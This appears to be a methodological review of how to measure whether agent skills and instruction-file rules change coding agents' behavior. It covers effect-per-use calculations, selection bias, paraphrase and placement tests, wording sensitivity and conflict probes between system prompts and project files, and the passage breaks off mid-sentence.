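Suppose an agent succeeds in 500 of 1,000 runs without a skill and in 540 of 1,000 runs with the skill available. Making it available raised success by 4 percentage points. The agent opened the skill in 400 of the 1,000 runs where it was available. If the skill's availability changed nothing in the other 600, all 40 extra successes came from the 400 runs where the agent opened it, so the effect per use is 40/400, or 10 percentage points.

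In general, if the agent opens the skill in a share $\pi$ of runs,

$$\tau_{\text{offer}} = \pi\,\tau_{\text{opened}} + (1-\pi)\,\tau_{\text{unopened}},$$

where the two terms on the right are the average effects of the offer on runs that open the skill and runs that don't. Setting $\tau_{\text{unopened}}$ to zero gives $\tau_{\text{opened}} = \tau_{\text{offer}}/\pi$, which is 4/0.4 in the example.

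An agent reads a skill's description even when it never opens the skill, and Zhang cites evidence that names and descriptions alone can alter behavior. If the description raised success by 2 percentage points in the 600 runs where the agent didn't open the skill, it would account for 12 of the 40 extra successes. That would leave 28 for the 400 runs where the agent did open it, an effect per use of 7 points.

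The estimated effect per use is also less precise than the estimated effect of offering the skill. If the 95% interval for the 4-point effect runs from −1 to +9, dividing by 0.4 gives an interval from −2.5 to +22.5. Both intervals include zero, so the division doesn't strengthen the evidence that the skill has an effect.

A developer deciding whether to install the skill needs to know the effect of offering it to the agent. Its effect when opened helps the developer decide what to fix. If a skill adds 10 points when opened but the agent opens it in only 40% of runs, it probably needs a better description rather than better instructions.

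The same division can expose an implausible result. Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills, then offered those skills to agents in new sessions. The success rate fell by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.5 in Codex and by 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. In 10 of 12 audited runs, however, the agent never read or mentioned the skills. If that share held generally, using the skills would have lowered the success rate by nearly 70 points, which is more than either agent's success rate without skills (46.8% and 36.0%). The researchers chose the audited runs for their extreme results, so those runs may be unusual. If they are not, something else probably lowered the scores.

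### Why runs that opened the skill are a biased sample

A developer with a log of past sessions might skip the baseline arm and compare runs that opened the skill with runs that didn't. The agent chose whether to open the skill in each run, so the two groups can differ in other ways.

Suppose half of the 1,000 runs are on easy tasks, which the agent solves 80% of the time, and half are on hard tasks, which it solves 20% of the time. The agent opens a useless skill in 300 of the easy runs and 100 of the hard ones. Runs that opened the skill succeed 65% of the time and the others 40%, so the useless skill appears to add 25 percentage points.

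The published SkillsBench rates show how far this comparison can stray. For four models in OpenHands, the table compares it with the estimate from the formula above, which assumes that unopened skills had no effect:

| Model | Runs that opened a skill | Success, opened | Success, unopened | Difference | Effect of offering | Effect per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 58% | 57% | 49% | 8 points | 20.6 points | 36 points |
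| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 69% | 34% | 35 points | 19.0 points | 35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74% | 55% | 48% | 6 points | 11.1 points | 15 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 46% | 30% | 12% | 18 points | 4.1 points | 9 points |

For Kimi K2.6, the comparison would miss most of the benefit. If the formula's assumption holds, the runs where Kimi opened a skill would have succeeded about 22% of the time without it, compared with 49% for the runs where it didn't open one. Kimi seems to have opened skills mainly on tasks that were hard for it. Flash Lite may have done the opposite, which would make its skills look more helpful than they were, but its effect per use is uncertain by roughly 14 points either way.

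In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) gave 17 models a search tool that returned the full text of up to three skills. For every task on which a model retrieved a skill, they compared the result with a run on the same task without the tool.

On 80 short Python problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31.6 points higher where it retrieved a skill than where it didn't. But on the problems where it retrieved one, it scored 9.1 points lower than it had without access to skills. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern in all three samples of problems. On a different set, three of 13 models showed the opposite pattern. They scored lower where they retrieved a skill than where they didn't, but where they retrieved one, they scored higher than they had without access to skills.

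Matching tasks removes differences in difficulty, but Zhang argues that it doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The agent decides during the run whether to retrieve a skill, and the decision can depend on how the run is going.

Suppose an agent starts one task well in half of its runs and badly in the other half. It succeeds 90% of the time after a good start and 10% after a bad one, and it opens a useless skill after every bad start and never after a good one. Runs that opened the skill succeed 10% of the time, while baseline runs on the same task succeed 50% of the time, so the skill appears to lower the success rate by 40 percentage points. Runs that didn't open it appear to gain 40 points. A large difference between unopened runs and the baseline is therefore a warning sign that the comparison is misleading.

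Cho and Park gave both runs of a task the same random seed, but the runs can still diverge because their prompts differ. The bias should be small if the models searched before they tried to solve the problem. Dividing the effect of offering skills by the rate at which the models opened them avoids the bias because it uses every run in both arms, but it still assumes that unopened skills have no effect.

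### Making the agent read the skill

Researchers can also load a skill into the agent's context instead of letting the agent choose whether to read it. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 98 public software-engineering skills, with ten tasks for each, generated from what the skill claims to teach. The researchers ran every task once with the skill and once without it in each of four combinations of model and harness, for 3,920 pairs of runs. In the runs with the skill, the prompt began with the harness's command for loading a skill, which put the whole document into the agent's context.

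On average, the agent's work passed 76.6% of automated checks without the skills and 76.9% with them. The agent had every skill in its context, so unopened skills can't explain the near-zero difference.

For each skill, the researchers averaged the four combinations to get one difference per task, then tested the ten differences by flipping their signs. As in McNemar's test, each difference is equally likely to favor either arm if the skill has no effect. Ten differences have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sign patterns. The p-value is the share of those patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. If all ten differences favor the skill, only the observed pattern and the pattern with every sign reversed have averages that far from zero, so p = 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

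The largest gain, 17.7 points, came from a skill for Viper, a Go configuration library. All 40 runs with the skill used Viper. Without the skill, 20 of 40 runs used it, and agents often wrote their own configuration loader and failed the checks. The largest loss, 17.0 points, came from a skill on asynchronous Python code, which lowered the score by at least 16 points in each of the four combinations.

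Han and colleagues attribute many losses to agents following a skill's template instead of the task. In one example, the task named a folder for four workflow files, but Claude Haiku 4.5 put them where the template said, and its score fell from 100% to 12.5%. Among the 118 pairs in which the skill lowered the score by at least 50 points, files were missing or misplaced in 39 runs with the skill and in none without it. This difference is partly due to how the pairs were selected, since a run without the skill must score well for the loss to be that large. A fairer comparison would count missing files in the no-skill runs of the 122 pairs in which the skill raised the score by at least 50 points.

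A developer deciding whether to install a skill needs to know how the agent performs when it can choose whether to read it. Forced reading doesn't measure this, because the agent can't ignore a skill that doesn't suit the task, as it might rightly do if given the choice. Running three arms, with the skill withheld, offered and forced, would show both the effect of the text and how much the agent's choice helps or hurts performance.

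### SkillTester's scoring rule

Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills*, leave the choice to the agent and deal with it in the scoring. Their tool, SkillTester, runs each task once with the skill and once without it, then gives a score from 0 to 100:

- 0 if the agent never opened the skill, or failed with it
- 100 if the agent succeeded with the skill and failed without it
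- a score based on tokens and time if both runs succeeded, with 50 for equal cost and a minimum of 20

The tool gives a skill no credit if the agent never opened it, so skills aren't credited for successes they had no part in. But the scale has no negative values, so a skill that breaks a working task gets the same 0 as one that fails to fix a broken task. Lucky runs therefore raise the average without being offset by unlucky ones.

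Suppose an agent opens a useless skill every time, and solves each task half the time at the same cost with or without it. In a quarter of the pairs, only the run with the skill succeeds, which scores 100. In another quarter, both runs succeed, which scores 50. The remaining half score 0, so the useless skill averages 37.5 out of 100.

### A skill alone and among decoys

An agent often has to choose among several skills. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "routing" for deciding which retrieved skill to use at each step. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, August 2026), a study from NVIDIA, describes a way to measure routing's effect.

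The experiment has two versions. In the isolated version, the workspace contains only the target skill, while the group version adds decoys, such as skills for debugging an API or planning a release. The decoys also stay in the baseline arm, so that any effect of simply having skills in the workspace isn't attributed to the target skill.

The routing premium is a skill's effect among decoys minus its effect in isolation. If a skill raises the score by 0.20 in isolation and by 0.12 among decoys, the premium is −0.08, which suggests that its description doesn't distinguish it well enough from the decoys. Kevin and colleagues say that the isolated result measures the skill's content. Forcing the agent to read the skill would measure the content more cleanly, because an agent can ignore a skill even when it is the only one available.

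A separate stress test varied the number of visible skills from 1 to 50. The target skill's effect stayed between 0.133 and 0.149 with up to 20 skills visible. With 50 visible, the pass rate with the skill fell to 0.55, and the average run took 1,290 seconds, compared with 258 seconds with one visible.

Over the study's 947 main paired cases, the average score rose from 0.53 without the target skill to 0.75 with it. Part of this gain is automatic, because one of the six measures averaged into the score is whether the agent read the expected SKILL.md, which is absent from the baseline arm. The accuracy measure also includes a question about whether the agent identified the correct skill. The measure least affected by this, whether the agent achieved the user's goal, rose from 0.47 to 0.69.

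### What the agent did with the skill

Researchers can use execution logs, also called trajectories, to see how a skill changed the agent's work. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. Skills raised success by 4.6 to 19.5 points in all nine combinations. The prompt in the skill arm also asked the agent to consult and use the skills, so the gains combine the effects of the skills and the request.

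On 32 of the 87 tasks (36.8%), the same skills raised success in some combinations and lowered it in others. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a skill's value depends on whether the model and harness can carry out its procedure. The count is weak evidence for this because each arm had only three runs per task. Even if skills had no effect, a task with a 10% success rate in every combination would show at least one apparent gain and one apparent loss about 75% of the time. With a 50% success rate, it would show both about 95% of the time.

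The trajectories are better evidence. One task asks for an exam schedule and allows any method, but its skills favor integer programming, which searches for an exact optimum. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without the skills and timed out in all three with them. In a successful run without the skills, it used a simpler approximate search. In one of the failed runs, it fixed an error in its integer program and then kept debugging until time ran out. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills. In one of them, the system also terminated its solver, but the model switched to an approximate method.

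One task chosen for its extreme results can't show how common this is, but the log shows how the skill could have caused the failures. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) warns that without such a log, a failed run may reflect a poor decision about when and how to apply the skill rather than bad content in the skill.

How the agent combines skills also matters. On 41 tasks with at least three skills each, Cheng and colleagues kept the skills fixed and added instructions about which skills to use at each step and which files to pass on. Success rose by 6.5 to 11.4 points in the three combinations they tested.

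### How many skills help

The studies give very different answers, partly because they count different things:

| Study | What it counts | Better | No change or none detected | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 98 skills, by significance | 4 (4%) | 92 (94%) | 2 (2%) |
| Han and colleagues | The same 98 skills, by sign | 47 (48%) | 3 (3%) | 48 (49%) |
| Kevin and colleagues | 947 paired cases, by sign | 689 (73%) | 171 (18%) | 87 (9%) |

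The second row counts average changes that round to zero as no change. Chance would produce this even split between gains and losses if most of the skills did nothing. The 73% in the last row is more generous because it counts individual cases instead of skills and uses the score that rewards the agent for reading the skill.

In SkillsBench, skills raised the average success rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%, over 18 combinations of model and harness. Gains ranged from 9.7 points in mathematics to 28.8 in natural science. Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, but the largest drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 runs, so some of these losses may be due to chance.

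Task selection probably explains much of the gap between this 16.6-point gain and the 0.3 points in SWE-Skills-Bench. Li and colleagues required tasks to be much easier with the skills and rejected those that showed no measurable difference with and without them, so their average describes tasks on which skills were likely to help. Subject matter explains less of the gap, since the gain on their software-engineering tasks was still 11.6 points.

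The labels in SWE-Skills-Bench are also fragile because each skill has only ten tasks. At a threshold of 0.05, testing 98 useless skills would produce up to five false positives on average, and SWE-Skills-Bench found six significant effects. The Viper and asynchronous Python results are large and consistent enough to be credible. The other four are between 3 and 5 points, and some or all could be due to chance.

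The test can also miss large effects. A skill for the testing framework Vitest raised the average score by 10.1 points but counts as having no detected effect, while another skill that added 3.2 points counts as helpful. The Vitest gain came mostly from GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, where the score rose by 41.3 points. That agent installed the testing tools on four of the ten tasks without the skill and on all ten with it. The other three combinations of model and harness installed them almost every time even without the skill.

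Labels for a single combination are even less reliable. About 69% of all pairs had the same result with and without the skill, which leaves roughly three nonzero differences out of ten. A sign-flip test on three differences can't give a p-value below 0.25.

Han and colleagues also found that the effects of 40 of the 98 skills changed sign between Codex and Claude Code with the same model, Kimi K2.6. They take this as evidence that a skill's value depends on the harness. The Vitest logs support this in one case, but if the skills had no effect, nearly half of the measured effects would still change sign by chance.

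## Changing a rule's wording, position or meaning

A researcher can also edit a rule instead of removing it, to test whether the agent acts on the rule's content. An agent that does should behave as before when the edit only rephrases, moves or reformats the rule. If the edit changes the rule's meaning, such as by raising a limit from 80 characters to 100 or renaming a required marker, the agent's behavior should change to match.

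Neither a paraphrase test nor a change-of-meaning test is enough alone. An agent that never reads the instruction file passes every paraphrase test, because its behavior can't depend on wording it hasn't seen. An agent that passes a change-of-meaning test under one phrasing may fail it under another. These edits each alter one rule, whereas shuffled and random rule files alter many at once.

### A worked example

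Suppose an instruction file says "Break a line only when it would exceed 80 characters." The researcher writes a second wording, "Lines may run to 80 characters; wrap anything longer", and then a copy of each with a limit of 100. The informative cases are statements that would take 81 to 100 characters on one line. The agent should break them under the limit of 80 and leave them whole under the limit of 100. The table gives the share of these statements that the agent breaks (the numbers are invented):

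| | "Break a line only when…" | "Lines may run to…" |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 80 | 92% | 88% |
| Limit of 100 | 14% | 30% |

Without any rule, the agent breaks 55% of the lines. Changing the limit shifts that rate by 78 percentage points under one wording and 58 under the other, so the agent is clearly using the number. An agent that ignored the file would break about 55% in all four cells. An agent that broke more lines whenever a file mentioned line length would have a high rate in all four, and a researcher who tested only the limit of 80 would mistake this for obedience. The researcher also has to switch off any automatic formatter, because it would override the agent's line lengths.

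The two wordings give similar results at a limit of 80 characters but differ by 16 points at 100. The paraphrase changed the rule's meaning, so the gap is not a failed paraphrase test. "May run to" only permits long lines, while "only when" forbids breaking them early. An agent that breaks a 90-character statement under the limit of 100 therefore violates only the "only when" wording.

Renaming a required marker works the same way and is easier to score, because an agent is unlikely to write either name unprompted. The new name should appear about as often as the old one did, and the old one should disappear. If the old name persists, the agent is probably copying it from existing code.

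Some changes of meaning affect agents' behavior much more than others. The sentence that Xu and Wu added about trusting existing code raised the share of choices matching that code by more than 85 percentage points in both agents they tested. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave language-model agents folders of public-service records. Nine models produced a document or set themselves a task in 17% of runs under open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want", and in 19% when told to look at the files and see what needed doing. In the main experiment, which had ten models, the rate rose from 18.7% under the open-ended prompts to 86.0% when the prompt explicitly requested a summary file.

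A person would read "see what needs doing" as a request for work, but the prompt names no specific output. Before the first run, the researcher should therefore write down how each change in meaning ought to affect the agent's output. Otherwise, if the output stays the same, the researcher can't tell whether the agent ignored the edit or the edit required nothing new.

### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

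Rewording a rule can easily remove its requirement, as happened in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026). The study had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and varied how the prompt described an environmental regulation, with the stated aim of keeping its content constant. One version said that large purchases must use certified vendors. Another said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering large purchases. When the prompt mentioned no penalty, compliance fell from 100% with the first version to 40% with the second for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 100% to 32% for Gemma 4 31B. But the second version doesn't say what the regulation requires, so a model that chose an uncertified vendor did not break the rule as written.

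Liu and colleagues guard against this by fixing who holds the attitude, what kind of attitude it is, and what it is about before they write any variants of a social rule. For a coding rule, the equivalents would be the required action, the code it applies to, the conditions that trigger it, and whether it is binding. "Prefer short functions" is not a paraphrase of "functions must be short" because it is less binding. Replacing "at most 80 characters" with "under 80" also changes the rule, since a line of exactly 80 characters is no longer allowed.

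Researchers often automate part of the check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, a study of shopping agents, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) had a model write about five times as many paraphrases as they needed. They converted each one to a numerical representation of its meaning, then discarded those whose similarity to the original was below 0.80 and near-duplicates whose similarity to another variant was above 0.965. A filter like this catches a paraphrase that is off topic, but it would probably miss a changed number or a dropped "only", since the rest of the wording stays almost the same.

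A language model can also judge the rewrites. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) used one to check reworded programming tasks and compared its grades with those of human annotators on a sample. The judge agreed with the annotators 99% of the time, but its macro-F1 score, which weights rare and common grades equally, was only 0.75. It was therefore much less reliable on the rare grades, which presumably mark bad rewrites.

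For a rule with clear pass and fail cases, a more direct check is to write a dozen sample outputs, including borderline ones, and ask people which comply. Each person should see only one wording. If readers of both wordings accept and reject the same samples, the wordings are equivalent for the experiment's purposes. In the line-length example, a sample with a 90-character statement split in two would have exposed the problem.

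### Moving one rule around the files

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) kept one rule's sentence fixed and changed what surrounded it. The rule told Claude Code to begin the body of every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`, and gave an internal code-audit system as the reason. McMillan chose this marker because a script can detect it, no model writes it by default, it applies to every coding task, each function gives one observation, and it is too simple for an agent to misunderstand.

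The study, from May 2026, covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions in two TypeScript projects. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each version of the files got 50 sessions. In the main project, these were ten attempts at each of five tasks, which ranged from adding a small endpoint to building an analytics page.

In the baseline sessions, which had no instruction file, none of the 524 functions in the main project carried the marker. Including the baselines for the second project and two other models, the total was 0 of 1,669. In the reference condition, which had a 250-line CLAUDE.md with the rule at the top and no other files, 67.7% of functions carried the marker. Because the baseline is zero, the adherence rate here equals the instruction effect.

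McMillan then varied four factors:

| Factor | Versions | Functions with the marker | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | 0.16 |
| Position of the rule | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | 0.83 |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, with AGENTS.md and two files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | 0.19 |
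| Contradicting line | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% | 0.76 |

McMillan tested a marker rule in CLAUDE.md against a contradicting line in AGENTS.md, which told the agent not to put comments inside function bodies, except for documentation. Claude Code doesn't load AGENTS.md by default, so McMillan added an import command to CLAUDE.md. The comparison used sessions with the marker rule in the middle or at the bottom of CLAUDE.md. The contradiction made no visible difference, but the marker rule was always the more specific of the two and always in the main file. Separating these two advantages requires counterbalancing which rule is more specific and which is in the main file.

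None of the four factors had a statistically significant effect, and neither did the three combinations of two factors that McMillan tested. A nonsignificant result can come from having too little data, so McMillan also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. The Bayes factor was 0.096 for file size, which favors no effect over an effect by about 10 to 1, and 0.053 for the contradicting line, which favors no effect by about 19 to 1.

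These ratios depend on the effect size assumed under the alternative hypothesis, which was large in the default settings. Under the narrowest setting McMillan tried, where an effect of roughly 10 points would be typical, the evidence still favored no effect, but only by about 5 to 1. The factor for file size also tests for a steady trend, whereas the observed rates rose up to 250 lines and then fell. A moderate disadvantage for very short files remains possible.

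The results for position and number of files have no such support. McMillan misreads the interval in arguing that the design rules out effects above about 6 points on these two factors. Six points is the interval's half-width, and the largest observed differences were also about 6 points, so the interval for moving the rule from the top to the bottom runs from about zero to a loss of 12 points. It would be wider if it accounted for the similarity of functions within a session.

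Adherence depended far more on the task than on the layout. It was 71.3% when the agent built the analytics page and 45.1% when it refactored a sidebar, although both tasks involved a similar number of functions. Under the reference condition, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the rule in 54.9% of functions, about 13 percentage points lower than Sonnet 4.6.

Adherence also declined within sessions. The odds that a function carried the marker fell by about 5.6% with each further function. At a steady rate, an agent that started at 70% would be at about 57% ten functions later. The actual decline was uneven, and in sessions with any omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. One of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline, while the decline on the analytics page was steep.

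McMillan noticed this pattern while analyzing the data and labels it exploratory. It is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is very strong and appeared again in the second project and with Opus 4.6. Its cause is less clear, because agents write different kinds of functions early and late in a session. On the analytics page, adherence in component files fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onward, while adherence in page and layout files stayed high throughout. An experiment that controlled the order of the work could separate the effect of writing a function late in the session from the effect of the kind of code.

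Results for a trivial marker may not apply to harder rules. An agent can break a rule like "update the migration when you change the schema" by misjudging whether it applies, and a longer file might make that mistake more common. McMillan also used only one phrasing of the marker rule, so the study can't show how much the phrasing mattered.

### Ten ways to ask for eight words

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, found large effects from exactly that kind of change. Their October study asked models short factual questions and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model answered 100 questions three times under each wording. These are the average results for eleven models:

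| Wording | Answers of the right length | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% | |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% | −2.6 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% | −10.4 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% | −20.5 |

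Negative wording can't be the whole explanation, because two of the negative versions did about as well as the plain one. Zhan and colleagues tested two other positive wordings on nine of the models. "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" lowered compliance by 6.7 points, from 54.9% to 48.2%. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which puts the number last, lowered it by 18.2 points.

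The 18.2 points are not purely an effect of position, because that sentence is also longer than the plain one and uses "should" instead of a command. The other long sentence shares both features, so comparing the two long sentences gives a better estimate of the effect of moving the number, a drop of about 11.5 points.

The averages also hide big differences between models:

| Model | Plain wording | Number last | "Avoid using any number…" |
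|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.3% | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.3% | 56.7% | 42.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3% | 21.7% | 5.0% |

Putting the number last lowered Opus 4.8's score by 45 points but did not lower Sonnet 4.6's, while the "avoid" wording lowered Sonnet's score but not Opus's. A comparison of models under one wording can therefore depend on which wording the researcher chose. In another set of wordings, "Use no word count except N" reversed 24.1% of the pairwise rankings and changed which model ranked first.

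Differences in meaning are unlikely to explain these results. Five people judged whether each of a set of the wordings required exactly N words, and at least 90% of the judgments for each wording were "yes". All five people read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" that way, yet models complied with it 12.2 points less often than with the plain wording.

The effect of "avoid" depends on the task. It lowered compliance by 33.2 points when the rule was to use a keyword exactly once and by 8.8 points when the rule allowed any length from 8 to 12 words. When the rule was to reply in JSON, it raised average compliance by 7.6 points. That increase came from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% to 55.0%, while the other five models fell by about half a point on average.

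### What differs between the two settings

McMillan's results don't contradict those of Zhan and colleagues, because the two studies changed different things. McMillan moved an intact sentence within a file, while Zhan and colleagues rewrote the sentence itself, moving a number within it. An agent's behavior could depend on a rule's wording but not on its position in the file.

The models differ as well. McMillan used Sonnet 4.6 for most sessions and found no clear harm from position, and the model was also unaffected when Zhan and colleagues put the number last. The "avoid" wording did lower its score by about 15 points, so McMillan might have seen a difference by rewording the marker rule.

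The rules also fail in different ways. Writing `// @tracked` is easy, and an agent breaks the rule by forgetting or disregarding it. Producing exactly eight words is hard even when a model attempts it, and under the plain wording the answers missed by less than one word on average. A phrasing that makes the number slightly less prominent may change whether a close answer has exactly eight words, but not affect whether an agent remembers a comment 15 functions later.

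Finally, Zhan and colleagues sent each question directly to the model, with no system prompt, and capped replies at 120 tokens. In Claude Code, the rule was one line among the harness's own instructions, the project's files and many rounds of tool use. The extra material might reduce the effect of a difference in phrasing, or it might give the agent more chances to miss a badly phrased rule.

Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 programming tasks for coding agents to vary the style of the request separately from its information. Across seven models, style had only small effects, which differed by model. Stating the desired behavior raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, and explaining the motivation raised success on feature requests by up to 7 points. This suggests that coding agents depend more on a request's information than on its style. But the study measured task success on user requests,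 and adherence to a standing rule could be more sensitive to style. The missing experiment would test a coding agent on several wordings of one rule, some that keep its meaning and some that change it.

### Robustness scores and placebo edits

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reduce sensitivity to wording to one number. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every task instruction in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of customer service. They then compared each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases with its accuracy on the originals:

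$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right).$$

An agent that solves 60% of the original tasks and 48% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.8 (48/60). This score varied substantially across 15 models, while most models handled tool failures and changes to data formats well. The newest models generally showed modest improvements.

Dividing by the original accuracy lets a researcher compare weak and strong agents, but an agent can score well even if its accuracy varies widely between paraphrases. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks with the original wording and 75%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 45% with five paraphrases. The average is 60%, so the score is 1 despite a 30-point spread. Because the score is capped at 1, chance gains on the paraphrases can't offset chance losses, so even a fully robust agent will average slightly below 1.

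Zhan and colleagues instead report the average over all wordings (42.5% for their original six), the worst wording (28.9%), and the gap between the best and worst (21.2 points). The gap shows variation between wordings that the average hides. But it is biased, because some wording will always score lowest by chance and the gap tends to grow with each wording added. Running the same wording several times shows how large a gap to expect from chance alone.

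Shimizu and colleagues put paraphrases on a scale with two reference points. Their agents decided whether to buy a product for a user or ask first. The researchers varied the user's standing instruction in three ways:

- Five versions changed the meaning, from buying only when confident to "Just buy the best match and take care of it yourself".
- Twenty-four paraphrases, counting the original, reworded one of those versions.
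- Eight placebo edits changed only surface details, such as the order of clauses or an added "Please".

A placebo edit, such as adding "Please", is very unlikely to change a rule's meaning. If paraphrases change the agent's behavior and placebo edits don't, the researcher should check whether the paraphrases really mean the same as the original rule. If placebo edits also change the behavior, the agent is sensitive to superficial wording, or its behavior varies randomly between runs.

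Shimizu and colleagues report that changes of meaning produced 3.8 times as much variance in purchases on weak evidence as placebo edits did (0.056 against 0.015). The corresponding standard deviations in the purchase rate are about 24 and 12 points, so the placebo edits moved behavior about half as much as the changes of meaning. This is a much weaker pass than the 3.8 ratio suggests. The paraphrases moved the typical model by only 4 points, so a few sensitive models may account for much of the placebo figure.

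### Treating wording as a source of variance

An experiment that tests a rule in only one wording estimates the combined effect of the rule and that wording, and more runs don't separate the two. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise points out that when a model grades other models' work, repeating a fixed scoring prompt measures the randomness of the grader's output but not the effect of the prompt's phrasing.

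Suppose a rule has an average effect $\tau$ over all reasonable wordings, and the effects of individual wordings vary around it with standard deviation $\sigma_u$. A study tests $W$ randomly chosen wordings with $n$ pairs of runs each, one run with the rule and one without. If $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair, the variance of the estimated average effect is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\tau}) = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{Wn}.$$

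Increasing $n$ shrinks only the term on the right. With $\sigma_u$ = 10 points and $\sigma_e$ = 70 points, and leaving aside differences between tasks, the standard errors are:

| Wordings | Pairs of runs per wording | Total pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 11.2 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10.1 points |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 6.7 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 5.4 points |

Running one wording ten times as often barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 200 pairs over 20 wordings halves it. The researcher should either run every wording on the same tasks or assign wordings to tasks at random.

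Testing a few wordings can improve the average without reliably showing how much the wordings differ. In simulations, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* recovered the right variance from three wordings on average, but the estimate from a single study could be far off. Even with no other noise, a 95% interval for the standard deviation from three wordings runs from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate.

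Liu and colleagues show that the number of model and wording combinations a study needs depends on its question. They tested five social rules in 268 combinations, then redrew smaller samples to see which conclusions would hold. Eight combinations were always enough to identify the rule with the strongest effect. With 40, the conclusions about individual rules matched those from the full set only 80.4% of the time, mainly because some effects were close to zero.

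Sampling wordings isn't always necessary. A developer deciding whether to keep a sentence already in AGENTS.md needs to test only that sentence, because no other wording is in use. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, explains that consistency across runs of one prompt supports conclusions about that prompt only, while broader claims require treating prompts as a sample.

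The tutorial also treats choosing which prompts are admissible as a substantive decision. Few developers would write "Use no word count except N", so researchers can learn little about ordinary instruction files from an average that includes it. Wordings from real files would give a more useful average, provided the researcher first checks that they all state the same rule.

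## Setting two instructions against each other

An agent may follow a rule equally often wherever the developer puts it and still treat one place as more authoritative than another. Suppose the agent follows a rule 95% of the time when it is in the system prompt and 95% of the time when it is in the project's instruction file. These rates don't show which place the agent would favor in a conflict. A conflict probe tests this by putting conflicting instructions in the two places and recording which one the agent follows.

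The two instructions have to be strictly incompatible, such as "Write commit messages only in English" and "Write commit messages only in French." "Keep functions short" and "Document every function" don't qualify, because an agent can do both.

Each instruction also needs its own arm, because an agent may fail to follow a rule for reasons unrelated to the conflict. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) included such arms when they tested six models from 2024 on pairs such as "at least 300 words" against "less than 50 words". The models followed a rule given alone in 75% to 91% of responses. When the user's message contradicted the rule in the system message, they followed the system message in only 10% to 46% of responses on average, although model developers intend the system message to take precedence.

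### Swapping the places

A conflict has two features that can decide the outcome: where each rule is and what it asks for. Counterbalancing separates them by running every conflict twice, with the rules in swapped places. Here is an invented example:

| Arrangement | Agent follows A | Agent follows B | System prompt wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the system prompt, B in the project file | 90% | 10% | 90% |
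| B in the system prompt, A in the project file | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 75% | 25% | 65% |

The system prompt wins 65% of conflicts on average, and the agent prefers A's content 75% of the time. A researcher who ran only the first arrangement would conclude that the system prompt wins 90% of conflicts, and one who ran only the second would conclude that the project file has more authority. McMillan never swapped the two rules when testing a contradicting line, so that result has the same ambiguity.

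Counterbalancing works poorly when the agent strongly prefers one rule to the other. If the agent follows rule A in 99% of runs when A is in the system prompt and 97% when A is in the project file, the system prompt wins only 51% of conflicts on average. That is close to the 50% expected if placement had no effect, even though moving A to the system prompt triples the odds that the agent follows it. This is another ceiling effect, and the remedy is to choose pairs of rules between which the agent has no strong preference.

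Geng and colleagues measured such preferences separately, by putting both rules in the user's message in both orders. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, for example. For the conflicts between system and user messages, they ran each pair in both directions and calculated

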